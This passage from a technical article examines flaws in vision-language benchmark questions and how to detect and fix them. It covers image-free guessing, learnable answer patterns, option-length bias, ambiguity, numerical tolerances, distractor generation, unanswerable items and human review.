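For the first two types, the models did worse than five independent guessers would. They sometimes declined to answer, and models that share preferences will also get the same questions wrong. The overall 46% is therefore weak evidence of how many of these questions depend on their images.

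Technical limits lowered the count further. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images, and to 38% even with them. The researchers limited most models to 128 tokens of output, which cut off some longer answers. On MMMU-Pro, the five models averaged only 10% with the images, far below the scores in the B-Clean experiment, so their blind results on that benchmark are not reliable either.

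The open-ended questions are more informative because a lucky guess is unlikely. At least one model answered 33% of the questions about infographics, but only 8% of those about scanned documents. Infographics often present public statistics that a model may already know, while scanned documents may contain details that few people outside an office would know, such as the total on an old invoice.

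Questions written by a model can also depend strongly on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four questions for each of 540 images, 120 of them charts or other graphics. Six open-weight models answered about 1% to 9% of these questions correctly without the images. On the source datasets' original questions about the same images, they scored 5% to 9% without the image and 40% to 69% with it. The models have at most 11 billion parameters, and stronger models might answer more questions correctly without the images. Even so, the results suggest that a test without images is much easier to interpret when the questions are open-ended.

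### Knowledge, luck and memory

A model can answer correctly without the image through general knowledge, a lucky guess or memorization of the test itself, and the remedy depends on the cause.

General knowledge should help models answer new questions as well as published ones, and several models will often share it. The DatologyAI Team give three examples. The first is how many stages a mosquito's development has, which a model can answer from biology. The second is the colour of a toilet, for which white is the obvious guess. The third is how often someone writes the digit 2 when listing the numbers from 1 to 30, which needs only arithmetic. A benchmark builder has to remove such questions or rewrite them so that the answer depends on something only the image shows.

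A sound question does not need to be fixed or deleted because one model guessed the answer without the image, and deleting it shrinks the benchmark without improving it. A builder can estimate the effect of luck by comparing the number of correct answers with the chance rate, and can reduce it by adding answer options or making the questions open-ended.

A model may answer a newly generated question without the image because it has read the paper that the figure comes from and remembers the result. LiveXiv uses recent papers partly for this reason. For older benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. They take this as a sign that the model had learned the dataset's patterns or seen leaked questions. Learning patterns can be enough to score well even without leaked answers, since a text-only model that they trained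 on chest X-ray questions outscored frontier multimodal models on new ones. A memorised question may still be valid for a model that hasn't seen it, so it is better to exclude it from the comparison than to call it faulty.

Changing the image can show whether a model is reading the chart or relying on memory. Suppose someone redraws the rainfall chart so that Denholm has the tallest bar and Corley the second tallest. A model that reads the chart will now answer "Denholm", while one that has memorized the original report will still answer "Corley". This test is especially easy to set up with charts drawn from stored data, because a program can produce the altered chart and its new answer key together.

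Removing individual questions that a model answers correctly without the image can also bias the remaining answers. Suppose a benchmark asks "Did the price rise or fall?" about 100 charts, of which 70 show a rise and 30 show a fall. A model that always answers "rise" without seeing the charts is right on 70. A blind filter based on this model would delete those 70 and keep the 30 falling charts, even though both kinds of chart need to be read to determine the answer. A model that always answers "fall" would then score 100%. If the builder instead keeps equal numbers of rising and falling charts, always giving the same answer scores 50%, and no question has to be removed because its answer was the more common one.

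## Answer patterns that a text-only model can learn

A question can pass a blind test, in which a model tries to answer without seeing the chart, simply because the model hasn't learned the patterns in the benchmark's answers. Suppose a generator writes numerical questions about charts and always includes at least one wrong option below the correct answer and one above it. With four options, the correct answer is then one of the two middle values. A model that guesses at random among 190, 290, 390 and 490 mm is right a quarter of the time, but one that has learned the pattern guesses between 290 and 390 mm and is right half the time.

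A learnable shortcut is a regularity that a model can pick up and use in place of the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found clear cases in two benchmarks. VSI-Bench asks about the number, size and position of objects in videos of rooms, and the answer to over half of its counting questions is "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects in a photograph is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one.

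Both benchmarks use templates, so these patterns come from the choice of scenes and objects and are not evidence about questions that a language model writes. But they do show that a model can easily learn a shortcut without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, then trained the open video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

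### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues propose that builders look for such shortcuts before release by training a text-only model on the test itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test has five steps:

1. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and keys in four of the folds.
3. Have the model answer the questions in the fifth fold, and score each answer.
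4. Repeat with a different fold left out each time, until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without this training.

For a multiple-choice question x, the score s(x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the correct answer. For a numerical question, s(x) is an accuracy score that gives partial credit for close answers. If s₀(x) is the model's score before this training, the benchmark's gain is the average of s(x) − s₀(x). Subtracting s₀(x) removes the effect of what the model already knew, so the gain measures what it learned from the other questions. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

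| Benchmark | Untrained score | Trained score | Gain | GPT-4o's blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | Not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

Text-only training did not raise scores on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, yet GPT-4o answered more than half of the questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge that models already have. An ordinary blind test, which skips this training, detects that weakness but can miss learnable answer patterns like those in VSI-Bench. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose builders had selected questions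 that need the image. These scores were similar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. Benchmark builders therefore need to run blind tests both before and after training.

The −0.7 result for MMMU is not clear-cut. The gain is 5.4 points when measured by how often the model's first choice is right, instead of by averaging probabilities. The model also had only about 610 MMMU questions to learn from in each round, compared with about 3,700 for VSI-Bench, and a larger set might have revealed more. The CV-Bench gain varied between about 13 and 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the test.

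Random folds can also put two questions about the same room on opposite sides of the split, so the model learns about that room instead of a general pattern. Keeping all the questions about a room in the same fold lowered the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

To find out which patterns matter, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, on features such as the object named in the question. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can usually estimate a dishwasher's size closely without seeing it. Ceiling lights vary much more, averaging 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. Synthetic charts could have the same weakness if the model that generates the data makes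 most sales figures rise, for example.

### Removing the predictable questions

Iterative Bias Pruning removes a batch of the questions with the highest s(x), runs the diagnosis again on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Each round needs a new diagnosis because removing questions changes the patterns. For example, once enough counting questions with the answer "2" are gone, another number becomes the best guess.

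Brown and colleagues produced the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with filters they wrote by hand for each type of question, not with this algorithm. For example, they filtered out objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54.0%. The table gives the results for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on the 10,000 template questions.

| Questions | Score with video | Blind score | Gap |
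|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the questions with the most predictable answers almost inevitably lowers the blind score. The gap between the blind score and the score with visual input is more informative, because removing 54% of the questions at random left it at 12.4 points on average. Automatic pruning within each question type, at the same removal rate, produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points. Selecting the questions by hand therefore widened the gap for this model, and the algorithm widened it less. The gap grew by more than three points for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest blind scores on the full benchmark, and it narrowed by half a point for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

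Brown and colleagues also pruned MMMU, where they expected little effect. They removed the 100 questions on which training had helped Qwen2-7B most, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals of 100 questions, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

The filters also changed what VSI-Bench measures. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, leaving 54 medium and 212 easy questions. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the filtered set as a separate benchmark whose scores should not replace scores on the original.

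Pruning can also create new shortcuts, as deleting the charts with rising prices did in the earlier example. Brown and colleagues warn of this risk but did not repeat the stress test on the pruned set.

The choice of questions to remove also depends heavily on the diagnostic model. In one comparison, the 200 questions selected using Qwen2-7B's scores and the 1,000 selected using the random forest's had only 68 in common. Two unrelated selections of those sizes would share about 39. A question about an ordinary dishwasher is also valid, so when benchmark builders control the data, as with synthetic charts, they would do better to vary the values than to delete questions.

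### A chest X-ray benchmark written by GPT-4o

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about model-written questions. The dataset has about 696,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote them without receiving the X-rays, by condensing radiologists' reports into bullet points and then turning those into questions.

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 training questions in ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, and trained their text-only model, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on the remaining text. It outscored the frontier multimodal models on new questions and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

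The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds because Pal and colleagues' human readers were three residents, doctors still in specialist training, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on 200 cases. The text-only model was also trained on 100,000 questions in the same style. Its score is strong evidence that ReXVQA contains learnable shortcuts, but does not measure its ability to read an X-ray.

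These shortcuts may not come from GPT-4o's wording. More than a third of ReXVQA's questions are about absent findings, and radiology reports often rule out the same few conditions, such as a collapsed lung. A model could learn which conditions are usually absent no matter who wrote the questions. Phi-3.5, a small multimodal model, scored 79.5% on questions about absent findings but only 36.4% on questions about present ones, perhaps because the first kind are easier to guess. Asadi and colleagues trained their model on complete questions, so their result can't distinguish shortcuts in the reports' content from shortcuts in GPT-4o's wording.

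### Patterns in options that models write

Training a model on the options alone comes closer to isolating the effect of their wording. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the text-only model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a set of questions from human examinations, it was right 39% of the time, against 25% by chance. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors to raise the number of options from four to ten, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% by chance. On an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options, it was right 61% of the time.

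The extra distractors could have helped Qwen3-4B. If it learned to recognise the six options that GPT-4 Turbo had added, it could ignore them and choose among the original four. If it did as well on those as it had on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to its actual 41%. Chandak and colleagues did not test this explanation, but figure questions could have the same weakness. In VeriSciQA, different models write the correct answer and the distractors, so any consistent difference in their style would reveal which option is correct.

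Some cues in MMLU-Pro are easy to spot. In one biology question, the correct answer lists six parts of a cell and is much longer than the other options. In one chemistry question, the correct answer is "0" while the other nine options end in "J/K". Other cues depend on meaning. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of "soda can" among Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose it because it is the only drink, or infer that the question is about recycling.

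Chandak and colleagues report 51% accuracy on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro for a model given neither the question nor the image, but duplicate questions may have inflated that figure. They combined two parts of the benchmark that contain the same questions, one as text and one as screenshots. If a random split put one copy in the training half and the other in the test half, a model that memorised the copies would score about 55% even if the options contained no pattern.

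Their results for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, show that filtering with an untrained model is not enough. Models that saw only the options did worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version produced by other researchers, than on the original. But after training, Qwen3-4B picked the right ending from the options alone 93% of the time on GoldenSwag and 87% of the time on the original.

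#### Length and position

Option length is the cue with the best experimental support. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 306 medical image questions in which the correct answer was longer or more specific than every distractor. They used GPT-5.4 to edit the options to remove this difference while keeping the same correct answer. Average accuracy across 17 model configurations fell by 6.58 points, and models chose the edited distractors 9.47 points more often. Some of that shift may have occurred because the edits made the distractors more plausible as well as longer.

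Long keys can raise a model's score even without any training on the benchmark, because many models already tend to choose long options. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared accuracy when the correct option was longer and when it was shorter. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the difference was 12.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.5 for GPT-4o and 43.2 for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A benchmark with long keys would therefore raise some models' scores much more than others'.

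People also write options that hint at the answer. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a program to guess answers from the options, it scored 57.8% on the medical benchmark MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%. According to *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, clinicians curated and labelled its items. The program's input also identified the dataset each question came from, which may have raised its score.

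The position of the correct option seems to matter less, at least in the benchmarks that researchers have checked. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) shuffled the options in six video benchmarks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. If the correct option appears in some positions more often than others, that could still help a model trained on similar questions, but a builder can prevent this by placing the correct option at random.

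Piercy and colleagues also tried five fixed rules that use no model, such as choosing the longest option, the one least like the others, or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule for each benchmark beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. They picked that rule after seeing the results, so someone who had to choose in advance would usually do worse. Gemini, given the same text without the video, beat the best rule by 10.8 points on average, so the text contains clues to the answer that these simple rules don't use.

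None of these experiments tested model-written chart questions, but the same checks would work on them. A builder could run the stress test once with the full text and once with only the options. A large gain in the second run would suggest that the options themselves contain the cue. Having one model rewrite the key and distractors together, in the same style and at similar length, might remove that cue while keeping the question. People would then have to confirm that the rewritten key is still the only correct answer.

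## Ambiguous questions, rival answers and missing context

A test-taker can read a chart perfectly and still be unable to work out the expected answer, even when that answer is true. This happens when it is unclear what the question refers to, when several answers fit the image, or when the answer depends on context that the test-taker doesn't have.

"How much rain fell in the second town?" is ambiguous. The second town on the rainfall chart is Barton (480 mm) counting from left to right, but Denholm (700 mm) in order of rainfall. Each reading has one answer, so rewording the question fixes it. "Which town had roughly 660 mm?" is clear, but both Ashby and Denholm fit. "Which town had more rain than usual?" is also clear, but nobody can answer it without the long-term averages.

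| Fault | Rule for a reviewer | Repair for the rainfall question |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | Every name or phrase picks out one thing in the image | Name the town |
| Several answers | A careful reader can reject every answer except the key | Change the number or the options |
| Missing context | The image, the supplied text and a stated level of general knowledge are enough | Draw the averages on the chart, or drop the question |

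The second rule also covers options that contain one another, as in the VeriSciQA item about star counts.

The third rule works only if the builder states what the test-taker should know. Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026), in *Chartography*, had professionals write 100 questions about charts from their own fields, such as survival curves and wind-speed maps. A question may rely on the field's formulas and conventions, but not on data from outside the chart. Three more experts checked each question, and the team revised or rejected any that did not support "a single defensible grading decision".

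### Vero's flags and HumbleBench's checklist

Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a model to apply similar rules automatically to *Vero*, a training set of 600,000 questions from 59 datasets. A training set this large can lose many valid questions and still be useful. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open multimodal model, examines each question with its image and can raise five flags, any of which removes the question. One flag is for questions that are not in English, and the table shows how the other four apply to the rainfall chart.

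| Flag | Reason for removal | Question it should catch | Weakness in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The image does not show what the question asks about | How much rain fell in Easton? | Removes the question even if the key is "not shown" |
| Ambiguity | The question is vague or has an unclear referent such as "this" | How much rain fell there? | May miss "the second town", which sounds definite |
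| Verifiability | The answer needs outside knowledge, or several answers are plausible | Which town had roughly 660 mm? | Removes questions that need only common knowledge |
| Numeric precision | The image does not clearly give the required number | How much rain fell in Barton? | Removes the question even if the key is right |

Sarch and colleagues give an example of each kind of fault. A question about a cemetery asked when "the place" was created, which could mean the cemetery, its tower or any of the graves. Another asked for one category's share of a pie chart. The answer key was 20.76%, which nobody could read from the chart because it had no printed percentages.

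The precision flag goes well beyond such cases. As the prompt is worded, the flag applies even if the question asks for an approximate value or a reader could estimate the value with only slight ambiguity. On the rainfall chart, it would remove every question about the height of a bar. That may be reasonable for training, where a program has to reward each answer automatically, but a chart test would no longer measure one of the main skills it is meant to cover.

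The prompt refers to the image and the question but not to the answer key. A model following it would therefore not flag "Which town had the most rain?" even if the key were Denholm, so a builder would still need to check separately that the image supports the key.

Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on filtered and unfiltered questions and compared its scores in five areas. Filtering raised the spatial score by 1.9 points, lowered the science and mathematics score by 1.8, and raised the chart score by 0.1. The average over the five areas hardly changed. We can't infer from this how many ambiguous questions the filter found, because training tolerates some faulty ones.

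People applied the rules for HumbleBench, a test about photographs rather than charts. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had GPT-4-Turbo write 41,843 questions from descriptions of the images. Each question had five options, the last of which was "None of the above". Four members of the team then compared every question with its image, using a checklist:

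- The question is clear and refers to something identifiable in the image.
- A person can answer it from the image alone.
- Exactly one option is correct.
- If the key is "None of the above", the image supports none of the other options.
- The distractors are plausible but clearly wrong.

They kept 43.7% of the questions unchanged, corrected the answer key for 10.8% and deleted 45.4%. One deleted question asked about the accessory worn by "the woman eating a hot dog", although nobody in the picture was eating. Another asked for the colour of a laptop that was silver and white, with both colours among the options.

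Unlike Vero's filter, the checklist covers the key and the options, so a reviewer using it would catch a key of 580 mm for Barton. But reviewers can apply the single-answer rule only to the readings they think of. Someone who takes "the second town" to mean Barton may approve the key of 480 mm without considering Denholm. Five people later answered 25 of the finished questions, and on three of those questions no option won a majority.

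The checklist also leads reviewers to discard questions that could be fixed. Reviewers could correct an answer key, but they were instructed to delete an ambiguous question, even if naming the object would have made it clear.

Adding "None of the above" to a chart question can make it ambiguous. If the options for Barton are 300, 470, 700 and 820 mm, most readers will choose 470 as the nearest value. With "None of the above" as a fifth option, a reader who measures the bar at 480 mm could defend either 470 or the new option. The question then needs a rule for how close an option must be to count as correct.

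### How precisely a chart can be read

Most chart benchmarks accept a numerical answer within 5% of the reference answer. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ChartQA, PlotQA and ChartBench among them, and describes the rule as balancing strictness against the difficulty of reading values by eye.

A percentage tolerance doesn't match the difficulty of reading a chart, because reading error depends mainly on the axis. Suppose a careful reader can place the top of any bar on the rainfall chart to within 10 mm. That error is about 1% for Corley and 2% for Barton, both well inside the 5% tolerance. For a desert town with 60 mm of rain, the same error is 17%, but the scorer would accept only 57 to 63 mm. The rule is too lenient when an axis covers a narrow range of large numbers. On a chart of air pressure that runs from 1,000 to 1,020 hectopascals, any two values on the axis are within 5% of each other.

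A 5% tolerance is especially loose for years. If the correct answer is 2015, it accepts any year from 1915 to 2115. ChartQAPro therefore requires an exact match for years, according to *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025).

Some benchmarks use narrower rules. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) reports that people's estimates from unlabelled charts consistently fell within 2% of the true value, and sets its tolerance at 2%. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which tests how well models convert documents into data, allows the larger of 1% of the value and 2% of the data's range for charts without printed values. The rainfall data range from 480 to 910 mm, so 2% of the range is 8.6 mm.

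| Rule | Accepted for Barton (480 mm) | Accepted for Corley (910 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the value | 456 to 504 | 865 to 955 |
| 2% of the value | 471 to 489 | 892 to 928 |
| *ParseBench-2* | 472 to 488 | 901 to 919 |

The reader with a 10 mm error would sometimes fail the last rule on both bars. *ParseBench-2* acknowledges that nobody has measured human reading error on its charts, so its allowance may be too small.

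Builders can also set a separate tolerance for each question. *SQuID* (2026), a test about satellite images, bases it on how much people's answers vary. For percentages, it uses the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between a person's answer and the median answer. About half of the answers are at least that far from the median, so if the key is the median answer, this tolerance would mark many of the annotators wrong. A multiple of the deviation would be safer.

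For *Chartography*, the expert who wrote a question also set the acceptable range, and the reviewers checked it. A wind-speed map may only show that a value is between 140 and 150 mph, while a child's growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to within half a centimetre. For a child 110 cm tall, a 5% tolerance would be 5.5 cm, eleven times as wide. Of the 100 answer keys, 51 have such ranges. Setting ranges this way takes expert time for every question, but it is the only one of these methods that accounts for the gridlines, the thickness of the curve and the resolution of the image.

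The choice of tolerance can affect which system looks better. *PlotPick* (2026) compared multimodal models with DePlot, an older tool that converts charts into tables. On PlotQA, the comparison between the two strongest models and DePlot depended on the 5% tolerance, because DePlot's accurate readings were closer to the true values.

#### Wrong answers that count as correct

A scoring tolerance can also cause an intended wrong answer to be marked correct. In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) study charts with misleading designs, such as an upside-down axis. Their dataset pairs each question with the correct answer and the wrong answer that the design should induce. They audited 17,300 of these wrong answers and found that 306 (1.8%) were within 5% of the correct one. A model misled by the design in those cases would still be marked correct. Another 87 were of the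 wrong type, such as a word where the correct answer was a number.

The way the researchers built the dataset may explain some of the 306. They took the wrong numbers that three models gave for a misleading chart and averaged them if they were close together. If the correct answer is 5 and two models answer 4.7 and 5.3, both are wrong by 6%, but their average is correct.

A further 1,311 intended wrong answers were between 5% and 10% from the correct one. These pass the audit, but a reply can count as both correct and misled when the same 5% tolerance applies to both answers, as in ChartAttack's scoring. Suppose the correct answer is 480 and the intended wrong answer is 510. The scorer accepts 456 to 504 as correct and 484.5 to 535.5 as misled, so a reply of 495 counts as both. In general, the ranges around two positive answers a < b overlap if 0.95b ≤ 1.05a, that is, if b is no more than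 about 10.5% larger than a.

If readers' estimates of a value can be off by e in either direction, a numerical distractor should differ from the key by more than 2e. Otherwise a careful reader's estimate can be closer to the distractor than to the key.

### Difficult distractors and second correct answers

Obviously wrong distractors make a question too easy, so builders ask models for tempting ones. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) uses a prompt, written for training data, that requires distractors to be "harder to distinguish from the correct answer" but forbids any that are similar to it. To follow both instructions, a model must find an option that looks right but is definitely wrong.

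Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, divide this work among several instances of GPT-4o. Their system, AutoConverter, starts from an image, a question and its key, and adds three distractors:

1. Proposers write candidate distractors, each based on one type of mistake, such as misreading the image or reasoning badly.
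2. A reviewer comments on every candidate, and the proposers revise them or drop those too close to the key.
3. A selector picks the three most difficult.
4. An evaluator compares them with the key and rates the question from 1 to 5, where 5 means that it is confident there is only one correct answer.
5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner changes the distractors and the evaluator rates them again, for up to three rounds.

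Starting from specific mistakes is a good way to write distractors that are both tempting and wrong. When the question is how much more rain fell in Corley than in Ashby, the correct answer is 290 mm. Using Barton's bar by mistake gives 430, using Denholm's gives 210, and adding the values gives 1,530, all of which are far from 290.

This works less well when the options are descriptions. One of AutoConverter's published examples asks what a painting focuses on, and the answer marked correct is Manifest Destiny, the belief that the United States was bound to expand across North America. One distractor is "focus on the sublime in nature", and the system's own note on why it is tempting reads "Visually correct". A viewer could reasonably choose it. The original human-written question had almost the same distractor.

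The selector makes it more likely that a distractor is also correct. Suppose a pool of 30 candidates contains one that is also correct. Picking three at random would include it 10% of the time. Picking the three that look most like a right answer would include it almost every time, because it would rank at or near the top. The resulting question would also seem difficult, since models that understand the image would split their choices between the two correct options. A builder can't tell from low accuracy alone whether a distractor has made the question harder or given it a second correct answer.

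Zhang and colleagues tested this part of the design by removing the evaluator and refiner. The table shows the results on MMMU for four small models.

| Distractors | Models' average accuracy | Average rating for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8% | 4.59 |
| GPT-4o with one simple request | 46.0% | 4.59 |
| AutoConverter without evaluator and refiner | 37.8% | 4.28 |
| Full AutoConverter | 40.7% | 4.69 |

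Without the last two steps, the questions were harder but were rated lower for correctness, as one would expect if some distractors were also right. However, the ratings appear to come from the same kind of GPT-4o evaluator that guides the refiner, which would bias them towards the full system.

Human checks are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues used AutoConverter on 9,450 questions from 20 datasets, including ChartQA, to build the VMCBench benchmark. Six PhD students reviewed every question rated below 5 and a sample of the rest.

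| Evaluator's rating | Questions | Reviewed by people | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 1,101 | 95% |

The rating is more useful for deciding which questions people should review than for deleting questions automatically, because half of the questions with the lowest ratings were fine. The refiner stops at a rating of 4, but 16% of the questions with that rating were still faulty. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping only questions rated 5.

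They removed every question that the students judged wrong, which left 9,018. Nobody reviewed 7,050 of those. If 5% of the unreviewed questions are faulty, as in the sample, about 350 bad questions remain, or 4% of the benchmark. Most of these probably had wrong answer keys in the original datasets. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AutoConverter introduced errors into only 2% of the questions rated 5.

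The evaluator checks for distractors that resemble the key, so it can miss a correct distractor that doesn't. For example, if a question asks which statement about the rainfall chart is true, and the key is "Corley was the wettest town", the distractor "Barton was the driest town" is also correct but doesn't resemble the key. To catch it, a verifier has to compare each option with the chart separately, without being given the key.

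### Questions that the chart is not meant to answer

Benchmark builders also write unanswerable questions on purpose, to test whether a model will output that information is missing. For example, a question might ask "How much rain fell in Easton?" when the correct answer is "not shown".

In *CHARTHAL*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a test mostly from such questions. They took charts from CharXiv and had o4-mini write questions and answers, using a separate prompt for each type. Human annotators then discarded unsuitable items, corrected the others, and added acceptable ranges where a reader could only estimate a value. Of the 1,062 remaining items, 823 are unanswerable by design. The table gives a rainfall example of each kind and the scores of two models.

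| Relation to the chart | Example | Items | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | How many goals did the home team score in May? | 269 | 20.82% | 65.06% |
| Missing information | How much rain fell in Easton? | 344 | 29.07% | 69.77% |
| False premise | Barton was the wettest town. How far was it ahead of Ashby? | 210 | 19.52% | 19.05% |
| Answerable | Which town had the most rain? | 239 | 70.71% | 50.63% |
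| All | | 1,062 | 34.46% | 54.24% |

Because 77% of the items call for some kind of objection to the question, GPT-5's overall score of 34.46% doesn't measure how well it reads charts. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Qwen on the answerable items and far lower on most of the others. With the same scores on each kind of item, it would have ranked above Qwen if fewer than about 39% of the items had been unanswerable. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of items the builders chose.

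Whether a model declines to answer also depends on its instructions. CharXiv's prompt specifies the reply to give if a question has no answer, whereas Wang, Cui and colleagues deliberately give no such hint. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that frontier models with ordinary prompts answered nearly all of its unanswerable questions. In one comparison, a strongly worded instruction to abstain raised the rate of correct refusals from 1% to 41%.

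Such instructions can make a model refuse more often without improving its choice of which questions to refuse. Tong and colleagues told 20 open models to choose "None of the above" if in doubt. The models then chose it for 37% of the questions where it was correct, up from 26%, but also for 11% of the questions where it was wrong, up from 5%.

Benchmark builders must therefore decide in advance how to score a refusal. In *Chartography*, Garre and colleagues count it as wrong unless the answer key says that the answer can't be determined. That is fair if every other question is answerable. But if a question lacks necessary information and the key gives an answer anyway, a model that correctly points out the problem is marked wrong and may score lower than one that guesses.

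#### How filters remove them

A filter designed to find defective questions will usually also remove questions that are unanswerable on purpose. Vero's relevance flag applies whenever the thing asked about is absent from the image, and the model that raises the flag has no answer key showing that the absence is intentional. An agreement filter does compare the verifier's answer with the key, but the verifier may invent an answer and so fail to match it. At its default setting, o4-mini correctly answered only 12% of ChartHal's missing-information items and 2% of its false-premise items, although it had written the questions itself. If o4-mini were the verifier, with a single try and no hint, the filter would delete almost all of these items.

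A builder can avoid this by labelling each deliberate item when the generator writes it and sending it through a separate check. Oamen and colleagues tell the model to write false premises using a number that differs from the real one by 20% to 30%, which is safely outside the usual tolerance. For Barton, that number could be 580 mm. The separate check then has to confirm that the chart shows 480 mm or, for a question about Easton, that the town does not appear in the chart.

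That check is necessary because a generator may report something as missing when it has overlooked it. HumbleBench's reviewers corrected the answer keys of some questions about attributes such as colour. In 55.7% of those corrected questions, the original key was "None of the above" even though one of the other options was right.

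## Human review and the errors that remain

Automatic checks delete some sound questions and keep some faulty ones, so most benchmark builders also use human reviewers, who can accept, edit or delete each question. Deleting is quick but loses questions that a small edit would fix, though editing can introduce new faults.

One example in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026), a corrected version of a benchmark about long PDF documents, is a question that asked for a company's "total debt". The company's filing listed several kinds of debt and lease liabilities separately. Adding the words "all debt plus all lease liabilities" made it clear that leases counted, but not whether to include $41 million of short-term borrowings that appeared only in a note. The final wording names the balance-sheet lines to add up.

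One reviewer can check each item, or two can judge it separately and a third can settle disagreements. *INTERCHART* (Iyengar, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about several charts at once, used the second method for STORM, its most difficult part. Two graduate-level annotators checked each question, and a senior annotator settled disputes. The annotators had instructions to find everything in the chart that the question mentions, take the answer directly from the chart, and flag ambiguous questions instead of guessing.

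### What reviewers removed

Human review removed more than half of the questions in InterChart's other two parts, DECAF and SPECTRA. DECAF's questions are about simple charts made by splitting up complex ones, and SPECTRA's are about related synthetic charts. Automatic filtering had already reduced DECAF from over 36,000 candidates to 5,800, and reviewers cut those to 2,809. They cut SPECTRA from 4,800 to 1,717, although a language model had already checked the answers by running Python code.

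These cuts of 51.6% and 64.2% are not error rates, because the six reviewers were responsible for the diversity of the questions as well as their correctness and may have removed sound questions that were too similar to others.

*ChartFI*'s reviewers cut 992 model-written chart descriptions to 896, a reduction of less than 10%. They also corrected invented numbers and misidentified maxima in the descriptions they kept, so more descriptions were faulty than the reviewers removed. The work took an average of 12 minutes per description, including the time spent selecting charts.

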